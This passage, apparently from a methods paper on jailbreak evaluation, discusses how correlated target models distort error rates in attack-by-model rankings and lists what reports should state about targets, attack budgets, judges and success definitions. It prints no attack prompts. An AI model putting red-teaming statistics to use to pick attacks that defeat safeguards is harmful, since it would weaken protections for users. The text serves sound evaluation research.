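independent targets. Ten targets from two families of five, with r at 0.8, are worth 2.4. For a gap of 10 points and a σ of 15, the chance of a wrong order rises from 7 percent to 23 percent.

A tester can reduce this problem by taking one or two models from each group. To check for it, the tester can leave out one family at a time and see whether the ranking changes. Neither step helps with models that don't exist yet. Developers will train future models against today's published attacks, perhaps by methods that no current model has used, and no formula based on current targets accounts for that uncertainty. The only way to test whether a ranking holds for future models is to publish a prediction, wait for the next releases and run the same attacks on them.

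This means that the calculated error rates are usually too low, but a panel is still useful because a single target has all the same weaknesses and also can't show the interaction. When the panel is small or plainly unrepresentative, it is more honest to treat the targets as fixed and make claims only about them than to report a coefficient.

### What a report should state

Readers can judge how far a result generalizes only if they know how the tester produced it. Anand checked 628 papers on language models and found that fewer than one in four stated whether the researchers had run their evaluation more than once. Chouldechova and colleagues treat each ASR as an estimate of a defined quantity, so a report should begin by defining it. For an attack-by-model table, it should give:

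- the population of targets that the claim covers, and whether the ranking is of attacks or of models
- each target's exact version, date of access, system prompt, filters and sampling settings, since companies can update a model without notice
- how the tester chose the panel, which targets are related and which ones the tester tried and left out
- each attack's settings, attempt budget and attacker model, and whether the attacker built the prompts on the target itself or on another model
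- the harmful requests, the definition of success and the judge's error rates, separately for each attack and target if possible
- the number of successes and attempts in every cell, with empty and predicted cells clearly marked
- the size of the interaction and the coefficient G, with intervals, and whether the calculation treats the targets as fixed or random
- any crossovers that matter to the conclusion, with the number of comparisons searched to find them
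- which results the tester repeated on new requests, another judge or a later release
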